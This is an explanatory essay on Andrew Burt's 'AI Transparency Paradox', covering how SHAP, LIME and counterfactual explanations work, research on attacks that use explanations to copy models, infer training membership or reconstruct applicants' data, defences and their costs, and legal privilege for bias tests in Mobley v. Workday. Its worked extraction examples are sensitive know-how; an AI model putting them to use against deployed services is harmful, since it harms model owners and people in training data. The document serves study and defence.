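# Andrew Burt's "The AI Transparency Paradox": the risks of explaining AI models

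## What Burt argued and what he advised

In "The AI Transparency Paradox", published in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2019, the lawyer Andrew Burt argued that explaining AI models carries risks. Transparency here means that people outside the team that built a model can get information about it. This information helps outsiders spot unfair decisions and gives them some grounds for trust, and Burt did not dispute its value. But he argued that it can also help someone who wants to attack the model or sue the company that uses it. This account relies on other writers' descriptions of the essay, chiefly two critical replies from the same month: The Next Web's *Researchers were about to solve AI's black box problem* (2019) and a blog post by the data scientist Boris Gorelik, *Is security through obscurity back?* (2019).

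Burt was then chief legal officer of Immuta, a data company, where he led lawyers who worked on automating legal compliance for data scientists. Before that he had advised the head of the FBI's Cyber Division on policy, according to ZwillGen's *Andrew Burt*, a biography on the site of the law firm he now advises. After the essay he co-founded bnh.ai, a small law firm devoted to AI. It later took the name Luminos.Law, according to IAPP's *Andrew Burt*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. It now operates as ZwillGen's AI division. Burt also runs Luminos.AI, a software company that grew out of the firm. IAPP reported that its first six products included tools for calculating bias, managing legal privilege and monitoring risk.

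Burt's businesses, which came after the essay, sell the kind of legal oversight it recommends. His argument may be right regardless of who profits from it, but advice to hire lawyers needs independent support when it comes from a lawyer who went on to offer the service.

### What an explanation looks like

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box model but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. For example, a bank might use a model to decide on loans. The model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a score, using thousands or millions of internal numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the scores matched past customers' repayment records. Nobody wrote down rules for calculating the score, so the bank's own engineers can print out every number and still not know how to explain a rejection to the applicant.

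An explanation is an output that gives the reason for one such result. Feature attribution does this by assigning each input a number that measures its influence. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more, the average applicant scores 60, and one applicant scores 35. The attribution might show −20 for existing debt, −10 for a short credit history and +5 for income, which add up to the 25 points separating this applicant from the average.

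SHAP, a common method of feature attribution, is built so that the numbers add up in this way. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with typical values for every input, swaps in the applicant's real values one at a time, and records how much the score changes each time. The order matters because inputs interact. The debt might lower the score by 15 points if it is swapped in first and by 25 if it is swapped in last. SHAP therefore averages each input's effect over every possible order. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so in practice the software uses a sample or a mathematical shortcut.

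LIME, the other often-cited method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs each through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights in that sum are the attribution, and they hold only for applicants much like this one.

A counterfactual explanation gives no weights, only a similar case in which the model would have decided differently. For example, the bank would have made the loan if the applicant had owed $9,000 instead of $14,000. The applicant can act on that, but a higher income might have worked just as well. Cheng, Varshney and Liu (2021) point out in their survey of the field, *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms*, that several different explanations of the same result can all be true. Each counterfactual also shows roughly where the model divides approvals from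 refusals, which helps both the applicant and anyone trying to copy the model or get around it.

By 2019 companies were under pressure to produce explanations of this sort. Amazon had dropped a hiring tool that favoured men for technical jobs, and Le and Miyara cite the case in *Overcoming AI's Transparency Paradox* as one reason firms fear scrutiny. According to BCG Henderson Institute, Apple's credit card business offered a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit in 2019, and Apple's representatives reportedly told her that they did not know why and that it was just the algorithm. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Although the case is therefore weak evidence that the model was biased, it is fairly good evidence that companies can be harmed by being unable to explain a model's decisions.

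Professionals who had to act on a model's output wanted reasons too. When Gorelik was developing a model to detect cancer, every physician asked why it had flagged a particular patient. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, added appeals against automated decisions, regulatory compliance and security audits to the list of uses for explanations, and noted that US civil rights and disability law might require explanations in some settings. Their inclusion of security audits contrasts with Burt's essay, which treats explanations as a security problem.

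### Three risks that fall on different people

The analyst James Kobielus describes much the same dangers in *Mitigating the Risks of the AI Black Box*, a Futurum Group column that does not name Burt. These dangers are false explanations, attacks on the model and legal trouble.

People can deliberately make a model's explanations false. LIME and SHAP both learn about a model by feeding it altered inputs, and Kobielus reports research in which such methods made openly biased models look unbiased. UNSW BusinessThink's *Beyond black box AI* describes work on similar vulnerabilities in partial dependence plots, which chart how a model's average output moves as one input changes. The researchers began with insurance pricing, where they had found little guidance on which tools could meet the rules on fairness and transparency. The model's owner is usually best placed to rig an explanation and mislead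 regulators and customers. They therefore have good reason to distrust a company's explanations, but this gives an honest company little reason to explain less.

Information about a model, even an honest one, can also help outsiders attack it. Kobielus's list of attacks includes inputs designed to fool the model, corrupted training data, model extraction (building a working copy of a model from its answers) and membership inference (working out whether a person's record was in the training data). The company loses its investment when its model is extracted. Membership inference reduces the privacy of patients or borrowers, who had no part in the decision to publish explanations.

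The legal risk is the one closest to Burt's profession. Kobielus warns that a company that fully discloses how it built and trained a model may attract more lawsuits and more attention from regulators. Companies seem to behave as if this were true. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they make public, found that they disclose less about their models' risks than about the models' capabilities, with a score of 32% for risks. It suggests that this is because capability results help to sell the product, while risk reports could make lawsuits from injured customers more likely. That explanation is plausible, but a low score cannot show why companies disclose so little.

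Two court cases complicate Burt's argument, because they show that a company may have to answer for a model in court even if it has published no explanation of it. COMPAS is a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get data on more than 18,000 people, and concluded that the program was twice as likely to mislabel black people as high-risk. The program's owner then faced a lawsuit, which the court dismissed, according to Le and Miyara. These events began with records of scores and criminal histories, and nobody had published an explanation of the model. In the other case, the insurer UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how long patients will need rehabilitation. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand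 over internal documents, including material on how its AI review board works, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*.

### The advice

Burt's first recommendation, according to The Next Web, was that companies recognise the downsides of transparency and include them in a broader risk model. That risk model would govern how they use explainable models and how much information about those models they share with others.

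This is hard to disagree with when put so generally. A 2017 article, *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, helps make it more definite by arguing that any call for transparency must specify what someone is to disclose and to whom. The article separates the collection of data, the development of the model and its use in decisions, and it distinguishes between oversight bodies, affected individuals and the general public. A bank working through the combinations might give a regulator its training data, a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and the public a summary of error rates. Each disclosure has its own risks, and a single policy of openness or secrecy would be wrong for at least one of them.

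Burt also advised companies to involve lawyers early. Under attorney-client privilege, clients don't have to hand over confidential communications in a lawsuit if they were made to get or give legal advice. According to The Next Web, Burt reasoned that this protection encourages clients to find out what their risks are instead of hiding possible wrongdoing. He wanted AI to follow the example of cybersecurity, where legal departments commonly run risk assessments and even the response to a breach. On this view, a company that tests its lending model for racial bias should do so at its lawyers' direction, so that a bad result does not automatically become evidence against it.

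Burt's advice addresses a real problem, because a company that expects every unflattering test result to come out in court has a reason not to test. But legal privilege lets a company learn that its model discriminates, keep the finding from the people affected, and decide for itself whether to fix the model. The privilege also depends on courts treating a routine engineering test as legal advice.

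Neither of these steps stops an attacker. For that, Kobielus recommends controlling access to a model's outputs and watching for abuse, adding random noise to the training data, and training the public model on the outputs of other models instead of the raw records. Noise tends to make a model less accurate, so security has drawbacks here, just as transparency does.

Burt had been working on data law for some years. *Andrew Burt*, his author page at the technology publisher O'Reilly, lists an article answering common questions about machine learning under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and another on why companies should care about debugging models. *Warning Signs*, a 2019 paper from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, covered the privacy and security of machine learning. For the IAPP, he wrote guides to removing identifying details from personal data,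 where the holder of a dataset must always consider what a determined outsider could reconstruct from a release. In the essay, he applies the same concern to explanations of AI models.

The phrase "transparency paradox" in Burt's title already had other meanings. In 2011 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used it for the problem that a privacy notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long for people to read, while one short enough to read leaves out what matters. In 2012 the management scholar Ethan Bernstein used it for his finding that workers in a Chinese factory did better when a curtain hid them from their supervisors. In 2013 the law professors Neil Richards and Jonathan King applied it to big data, which they said exposes private lives while its own operations stay secret. More recently, *The Transparency Paradox* described an experiment with 557 business students in which those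 who got detailed AI explanations reported slightly less autonomy than those who got minimal ones (3.73 against 3.84). None of these uses concerns whether explanations help attackers.

### How others received it

Gorelik thought the essay read like a case for security through obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. He granted that transparency creates openings for hacking and abuse, but argued that this was exactly why it was necessary, since the attacks would continue without it and be harder to defend against. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" (2025)* later developed the parallel at length, drawing on security researchers' long experience with openness, including a case study of how transparency norms evolved in anonymisation research.

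The charge fits Burt only in part. Obscurity is a bad defence on its own, but a bank can let independent testers examine its fraud model without publishing the exact amount at which it flags a payment. The analogy between software and AI is also imperfect, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* itself discusses challenges in AI that have no counterpart in security.

The Next Web objected to involving lawyers because it expected them to shield companies from ever having to share how their systems work. It complained that "we're trading a technical black box for a legal one." It also predicted that regulation would not help, a flat assertion about laws that legislators had mostly not yet written. The objection to legal privilege is serious and does not depend on that prediction.

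Other advisers thought that transparency lowers legal risk. In January 2020 a technology lawyer argued in Scott & Scott LLP's *Regulatory Compliance and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a lender whose approval decisions disproportionately affect minorities would find the case extremely difficult to defend without evidence of how the system judged each application. The article advised against using black-box models with regulated data or for decisions likely to end in court. Le and Miyara argue similarly, citing a Dutch court that barred the government from using a fraud-detection system because nobody outside the government could tell how it calculated risk. They work for Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring models, so they too have a commercial interest. The Scott & Scott article conflicts with Burt's advice less than it seems to, because it is about what a company can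 find out about its own model, while Burt is concerned with who else sees that information. The two do conflict when a company wants to show a court tests it has kept privileged.

Academic surveys have mostly repeated the claim. Cheng and colleagues invoke the "transparency paradox" without citing Burt, and state that explanations can be hacked and that releasing more information may make AI more vulnerable. In support, they describe a study showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated. That is evidence about false explanations, and it doesn't show whether true ones help an attacker. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) states in one sentence, in a list of paradoxes, that more transparent systems are more likely to be hacked or misused. Neither survey tests the claim, which would require comparing an attacker who sees a model's explanations with one who sees only its predictions.

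## What attackers can learn from explanations

Security researchers have made the comparison that those surveys left out. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, argue that the right baseline is the same attacker without the explanations. They call the difference marginal leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M measures how well an attack A succeeds, o is the model's prediction, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries the attacker may send. Only e differs between the two terms. Suppose an attacker's copy of a bank's model agrees with the original on 90% of new applicants if the attacker sees explanations, and on 85% otherwise. The marginal leakage is then five percentage points. Researchers can also express it as how many fewer queries an attacker needs to make an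 equally good copy when explanations are available.

Many published attacks don't isolate the effect of explanations, because the researchers also improved the attack in other ways when they added them. For example, Liu and colleagues used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, and identified training images much better than earlier attacks had. But they still did substantially better than the earlier attacks when they chose the parts without explanations.

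### Copying a model

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a weighted sum of three inputs, f(x) = w·x. The weights w are −3 for each $1,000 of debt, 2 for each year of credit history and 0.5 for each $1,000 of income. An applicant with $14,000 of debt, six years of history and an income of $130,000 scores −42 + 12 + 65 = 35, below the 50 needed for a loan. An attacker who sees only scores can find the weights by submitting three suitably different applications and solving the resulting equations.

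A gradient explanation is a feature attribution that shows how fast the score changes as each input rises. For this model it is (−3, 2, 0.5) for every applicant, so the attacker needs only one explanation. This saves only two queries here, but the saving grows with the number of inputs. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) copied a one-layer model that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels, using one gradient query compared with 784 queries for predictions.

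A counterfactual can reveal almost as much. The closest acceptable application to the one above, by straight-line distance across the three inputs, has about $3,400 less debt, 2.3 more years of history and $570 more income. These changes are in the ratio −3 : 2 : 0.5, the same as the weights, because the shortest path to the boundary between approval and refusal meets it at a right angle. The new application lies on the boundary, so the attacker also learns the cut-off. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) analysed attacks of this kind in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear classifier if the distance measure is differentiable, as straight-line distance is. A bank that only tells the applicant to cut the debt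 to $9,000 reveals less, because this gives the attacker one point on the boundary and they would need three.

Most models are more complicated than this. Milli and colleagues also analysed a two-layer network with h hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. The network then adds up the results using a second set of weights. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, and between boundaries the network is a linear model with a constant gradient. The attacker picks a random line through the space of possible inputs and uses repeated halving to find where the gradient changes along it. Each change in the gradient gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign. After h searches the attacker has found every unit, and solving 2h further equations gives the signs.

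The number of queries this takes grows roughly in proportion to h log h, however many inputs the model has. An attacker who sees only predictions needs at least on the order of d × h queries for a model with d inputs. The proof assumes that the units' weights are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues also showed that an attacker without explanations can estimate each gradient from about d extra predictions. Explanations therefore let the attacker use far fewer queries, but they don't reveal anything the attacker couldn't learn from predictions alone.

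In their experiments, a copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries. Gradients also reduced the number of queries about a hundredfold when the same kind of network classified photographs. For two larger networks the reduction was only about tenfold, and it almost disappeared in one case where the copy had a different architecture from the original. Oksuz and colleagues report that a later attack, MEGEX, needed 2.5 million gradient queries to match what a comparable attack achieved with 20 million predictions. They note that an attack needing this many queries doesn't show that every service offering gradients is cheap to copy.

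Lenders are more likely to give out counterfactuals than gradients, and some of the results for counterfactuals are worrying. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs that copies models trained on Adult, a dataset of US census records. With 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time, although the attackers knew only the distribution of each input separately. Even when they knew nothing about the data, their attack could beat a conventional one that used eight times as many labels and relied on knowledge of the full distribution. Copying was easier still when the service returned several varied counterfactuals, which also give applicants the most choice.

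Khouna, Ferry and Vidal went further and recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, but their attacker must be able to request the nearest counterfactual within a chosen region. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely allow this. A borrower who gets one refusal letter can't run most of these attacks, which mainly threaten services that answer large numbers of automated queries.

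### When the attacker can do without the explanation

Anyone who can query a model freely can run LIME or SHAP on it, since both methods work from the model's predictions. If the company withholds its own explanations, such an attacker needs some extra queries and perhaps loses some accuracy. Magara and colleagues tested how much such explanations help someone copy a model that works on tables of data, such as loan applications.

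Magara and colleagues started from Autolycus, an attack that Oksuz and colleagues published in 2024. It takes a few known cases, changes the inputs that LIME or SHAP ranks as most important, and queries the model with the altered cases to get training data for a copy. Magara and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of inputs and kept everything else the same. Across six datasets and five types of model, the copy's agreement with the original was on average 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random choice, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.77 to +1.35. With LIME's ranking, it was 0.64 points lower on average. The rankings helped in some cases, by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classified mushrooms, but they hurt in others and gave no systematic advantage.

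LIME's explanations also show range edges, which are more useful to an attacker. By default, LIME sorts each numerical input into four ranges and shows the edges of the range that the case falls in. Using these edges to choose new queries improved the copies by 6.7 points on average and by as much as 41 points. But the edges are only the quartiles of the data that the company gave to LIME, so they don't depend on the model. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did just as well in the 12 combinations of dataset and model where the edges had clearly helped. For some models, one example per class was enough.

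Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called Cutpurse, that uses no explanations. On datasets with numerical inputs, it beat Autolycus by 7.0 points even when Autolycus had LIME's full output. It did slightly worse on datasets with only categorical inputs.

These experiments covered the default versions of LIME and SHAP, and the attacker had some realistic data, saw the model's probabilities and knew what type of model to build. When the attacker had examples from only about a third of the classes, the company's edges were better than the attacker's own by 5.4 points on average. The researchers did not test neural networks, and they tested only the ranking of inputs. SHAP's exact numbers can reveal more. In the three-input credit model, each number is an input's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average for that input, so an attacker can work out all the weights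 from two explanations if the applicants differ on every input.

### Learning about people

Explanations can also help with membership inference, which means working out whose records were in a model's training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that the variance of a gradient explanation, meaning how widely its numbers are spread, could reveal this. Training tends to push the boundaries between a model's classes away from the training examples. At those examples, a small change to any input barely affects the output, so the explanation's numbers are all close to zero and their variance is low. Nearer a boundary, some inputs matter much more, and the variance is high. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance falls below a threshold, and can find a good threshold by training a similar model on similar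 data.

Half of the records in their tests came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on Purchase, a set of shopping histories, and on Texas hospital stays, but not on the Adult census data or on Hospital, a set of records of diabetic patients. This is probably because the first two models had memorised their training data. The Texas model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, while the Adult model scored 85% on both. Memorisation was not enough by itself, though, because the attack also failed on photographs, where the models were heavily overfitted but the variance differed too much from one image to the next.

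Explanations added nothing detectable once the attacker had the model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the right answer. To calculate the loss, an attacker needs a record's correct label and the model's probabilities. A service that returns only a decision and an explanation doesn't supply those probabilities, so its explanations could help an attacker more. The formula for marginal leakage therefore has to specify which predictions the attacker already sees.

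Some explanations reveal training records directly. One method explains a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most, and Shokri and colleagues used it to reconstruct almost all of some datasets that had many inputs. They found that people from minority groups were at high risk of exposure, because unusual records tend to influence a model more.

Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, since training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary. The success of these attacks varies a lot. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of an attack on brain-wave data from 58% to 77% by adding counterfactuals. An earlier attack by Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel used the distance between a record and its counterfactual. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, it identified 5.13%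 of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. On several versions of the Adult and diabetes data, it was close to random guessing.

In Shokri and colleagues' experiments, attacks using LIME did no better than guessing, but a later study found that they can. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of images. They measured the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other images. Guessing would identify 0.1%. With LIME's default settings, the attacker identified 10.3% in one set of photographs and 21.5% in a set of traffic signs. With SHAP, the figures were 5.0% and 28.8%.

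There are three reasons to treat these numbers as a bad case for the defender. The attacker practised on a model trained on some of the target's own training images, and when the researchers removed that overlap, LIME's figure for the photographs fell from 10.3% to 4.6%. The researchers also drew the practice non-members from a different distribution than the members, so the original attack may have learned partly to tell two kinds of image apart. When they used the same distribution for both groups, the attack found at most 0.52% of members with any of the seven methods they reported. The attacker also saw explanations but no predictions, so the results measure everything the explanations leak, including what the predictions would have leaked anyway, rather than marginal leakage.

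An explanation can also reveal private information about the person whose case it explains, even if that person isn't in the training data. Suppose the average debt at the bank above is $8,000 and a stranger's SHAP explanation shows −18 for debt. Anyone who knows that the weight is −3 can work out that the stranger owes $14,000. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact SHAP values allow perfect reconstruction of the inputs to a linear model. Luo, Jiang and Xiao approximately reconstructed the inputs to more complex models on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first has to get the other person's explanation, perhaps because that person shared it or someone breached a company's storage. An explanation usually reveals much more about the inputs than a prediction alone, so here it needs the same protection as the application.

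### Defences and their costs

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every case and no defence works in every case. The danger depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it, and what the attacker wants and already knows. A company therefore has to match the defence to the attack it is worried about.

Ben Hmida and colleagues reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, they searched for settings that leaked less. For the others, they capped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. LIME's figure for the photographs fell from 10.3% to 0.12%, but Anchors, a method that explains decisions with if-then rules, still exposed 20% of members in another set of photographs. The defences are not formally guaranteed to withstand a better attack.

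They put the average loss in usefulness at no more than 3.3%, but they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A blank explanation would get a perfect score. The result shows that the altered explanations were stable, but a doctor or a loan applicant might not learn as much from them as from the originals.

Differential privacy adds noise during training to guarantee that no single record can affect the model by more than a set amount. Explanations computed only from that model have the same protection. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' tests, differential privacy reduced the models' performance by between 2.5% and 10%. It protects the people in the training data, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or reconstructing a new applicant's details from an explanation.

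Defences against copying have a mixed record. One group added differential privacy to the process that generates counterfactuals, which lowered the quality of copies towards what an attacker could get without counterfactuals. A simpler defence, which altered explanations for images, changed another attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Limits on queries slow an attacker down, but the most efficient counterfactual attacks need so few queries that they can look like normal use, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Removing the range edges from LIME's output weakened Autolycus, but Cutpurse beat that weakened version by 16.3 points on numerical data.

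Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Like Kobielus, they recommend access controls and monitoring, and they would set access by a person's role. Access control protects stored explanations of individual decisions more directly than monitoring does, because an attacker who steals one doesn't need to query the model for it.

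In several of these defences, a company alters an explanation before releasing it, and the recipient usually can't tell why or by how much. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that whoever deploys a biased model can make its explanations hide the bias. As with the rigged explanations described earlier, the model's owner is deceiving others, so the result is not evidence that disclosure harms the owner.

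## Whether legal privilege protects what testing finds

What a company records about its own model creates a legal risk that defences against attackers do not reduce. Suppose a data scientist at the bank tests the lending model in March and finds that it approves 60% of white applicants but 42% of black applicants with similar finances. She emails the figures to her manager, who keeps the model running while engineers build a replacement. In October a refused applicant sues. During discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, the bank has to produce the email. The applicant's lawyers now have the bank's measurement of the disparity and proof that a manager knew about it for seven months.

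How much the knowledge matters depends on the claim. In a disparate impact case, the applicant complains that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, and the company's motive is irrelevant, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out. In such a case, the measurement is the evidence that hurts the bank most. If the applicant claims that the bank discriminated deliberately, the manager's seven months of inaction matter more.

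Not testing is also risky. CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer doesn't keep data on how its hiring affects different groups, a court or agency may infer that the effect was bad. But a bank that never runs the test avoids the problem Burt wanted privilege to solve, because it has no email about the results to hand over.

### What privilege covers

A company can claim attorney-client privilege for legal advice and work-product protection for documents that it or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021) that an opponent who shows enough need can overcome work-product protection, but that attorney-client privilege is absolute. Courts therefore read that privilege narrowly. Under either rule, the company has to prove that the protection applies.

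A model test usually has more than one purpose. The bank wants to know whether its lending model is lawful and whether it works. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, lawyers at Burt's firm, write in the IAPP article *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that most courts look at the primary purpose. The results are privileged if the bank ran the test mainly to get advice on discrimination law, but not if it ran the test mainly to decide whether the model was ready to launch, even if it copied a lawyer into the emails.

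A company can also lose privilege, which lawyers call waiver, by showing the material to outsiders, including regulators, or by sharing it too widely inside the company. Disclosing part of a report can expose the rest, so a bank that publishes one good result from a privileged test may have to hand over the bad ones. Eichen and colleagues explain that courts consider whether the company disclosed the part to gain an advantage, whether it released only the favorable findings, and how much detail it revealed.

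Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, even if the company keeps the privilege intact. The refused applicant's lawyers can't see the report prepared for the bank's lawyers, but they can request the loan applications and decisions and have their own statistician compare the groups. According to Eichen and colleagues, the applicant's lawyers can also question employees under oath about what the system does, even if the employees learned it only from the privileged report.

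### The method from Burt's firm

The IAPP article explains how a company can arrange its tests to fit these rules. It dates from between May 2024, when Colorado enacted an AI law that it mentions, and January 2025, when President Trump revoked an executive order that it treats as in force. It is about red teaming, in which testers try to make a generative AI system misbehave, but the authors include biased hiring decisions among the problems a red team might look for.

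They recommend two separate sets of tests. One covers performance and other business concerns, and the company should expect to hand over its results. Lawyers direct the other, which looks for ways the system could break the law. Different teams should run the two sets, and any outside testers should come from different vendors. Ideally, outside counsel runs the legal tests itself. Otherwise, it should hire and supervise the testers under a contract stating that their work is to help the lawyers give advice. The reports should link each finding to a legal risk.

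The company should share the results only with employees who need them to deal with those risks, and should track who those employees are. The authors consider it safest to give regulators and the public nothing from these tests, or as little as possible and only in general terms.

They took the two-track idea from a ruling about a data breach at the retailer Target. They cautioned that it might not apply to AI red teaming, where no court had yet ruled on privilege, and offered "no guarantees".

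### *Mobley v. Workday*

A court has since ruled on bias tests of a hiring tool. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its recruiting software. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for over 100 jobs through it and was rejected each time. He and three other named applicants say that Workday's AI features discriminate by race, age, sex and disability, but no court has yet decided whether they do. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. One of the features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

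In 2025 the applicants sought Workday's bias tests, asking for its internal data and audit documents. They argued that any privilege covered communications about the data, not the data itself. Workday replied that the data was its lawyers' work because they had had to select it. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler asked for fuller arguments, but the applicants never filed them. In her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), District Judge Rita Lin criticised their lawyers for this and other delays, and put the potential class at hundreds of millions of people.

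The applicants tried again in April 2026. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a firm that defends employers, gives the fullest account of their case. They argued that data scientists had written the test code, that regulations had determined what to test, and that adding a lawyer doesn't turn technical work into legal advice. They also argued that Workday had waived any privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by giving an outside auditor test data for another feature, Spotlight.

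Judge Beeler ruled for Workday in May 2026, holding that the data, code and results were all privileged, though she accepted that the tests were relevant to the case. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday had shown that its lawyers chose the data as well as ordering the tests, and that the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business. Workday had also shown that it had not given the data to a regulator and that only people who needed the material for the legal advice had access to it.

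The most important part of the ruling is how Judge Beeler handled the argument about facts. The applicants relied on *Upjohn*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision under which privilege protects communications but not the facts in them. She thought a 2004 decision, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, fitted the case better. Under *Suboh*, raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to collect and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal what the lawyer was thinking. For example, if the bank's lawyers tested only how the model treats applicants over 60 in two states, anyone who saw the dataset could guess where they expected a lawsuit.

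This reasoning is stronger for the data than for the results. A list of selected records may show a lawyer's thinking, but an approval rate is also a fact about how the model behaves. Eichen and colleagues say the bank's data scientist has to answer questions about what she learned from a privileged test. If so, it isn't clear how she could refuse to give the approval rates. The *Mobley* ruling protects the record of the results but doesn't settle whether she could refuse.

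Maatman and colleagues report that the court also rejected the waiver argument, because Workday had only mentioned outside the lawsuit that its bias tests existed and had not used the results to defend itself in court. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still keep the results private. Houston Harbaugh warns that the vendor would lose this protection if it argued at trial that its tests had found no bias.

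Workday did have to produce its records from the agency that checks federal contractors for discrimination, and its own EEO-1 reports, which employers file with the government to show the race and sex of their workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the court thought these documents could show what the company knew about possible disparities. This confirms part of Burt's concern, since the court treated a company's knowledge of a problem as a proper subject for discovery. But EEO-1 reports cover employees, not applicants, and don't record age, so they are a poor substitute for the tests.

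The applicants asked Judge Lin to overturn the ruling. On June 24, 2026 she left the decision on privilege in place, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so she did not decide the question afresh. Houston Harbaugh calls the ruling the most detailed federal treatment so far of privilege for AI bias tests, but it does not bind other courts, and a company with a less careful record could lose.

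### Whether the facts were really available

The applicants could in theory run their own bias test, but they would need records of who applied, how the software scored them and what happened next. Workday's customers own those records. In the same May ruling, Judge Beeler refused to make Workday produce them because it had no legal right to get them from its customers on demand. Judge Lin sent back the question of whether Workday possessed the data anyway, because the data is on Workday's servers. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the answer in July 2026 was no, because Workday stores the data in separate customer accounts that its contracts stop it from freely accessing.

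The applicants therefore have to get the records from the employers, but some employers responded to subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. In November 2026 Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a class. It argued, among other things, that their expert had not analysed age because the data from discovery contained no ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not ruled on that claim and will hear the motion on March 9, 2027. The applicants' lawyers are partly to blame for any gap, because they received a list of customers in October 2025 and had sent no subpoenas by the following January.

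According to a PYMNTS summary of *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026), Workday also had to produce the historical data behind its audits. The other accounts of the order list only the workforce and contractor records, so this may refer to data that Workday produced separately, or it may be a mistake.

The rule that facts stay discoverable therefore limits AI vendors less than it appears to. In the bank example, the bank holds both the test and the loan records, so the applicant's statistician can repeat the analysis. When a vendor holds the test and hundreds of employers hold the records, keeping the test private can leave job applicants without a usable measurement for years.

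### What happened in the data-breach cases

Burt took cybersecurity as his model, but courts in several data-breach cases have refused to protect the investigators' reports, starting before his essay was published. In 2017 a court ordered the insurer Premera to hand over one such report, because the only apparent change after the breach was that the investigators reported to outside lawyers instead of to Premera.

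In the 2015 Target ruling, which Burt's colleagues followed, the court did protect the work of a team that helped the company's lawyers advise it and prepare for lawsuits. Target also ran a separate, ordinary investigation to learn how hackers had got in and to respond. That investigation was not privileged, so Target's opponents still got an account of the breach.

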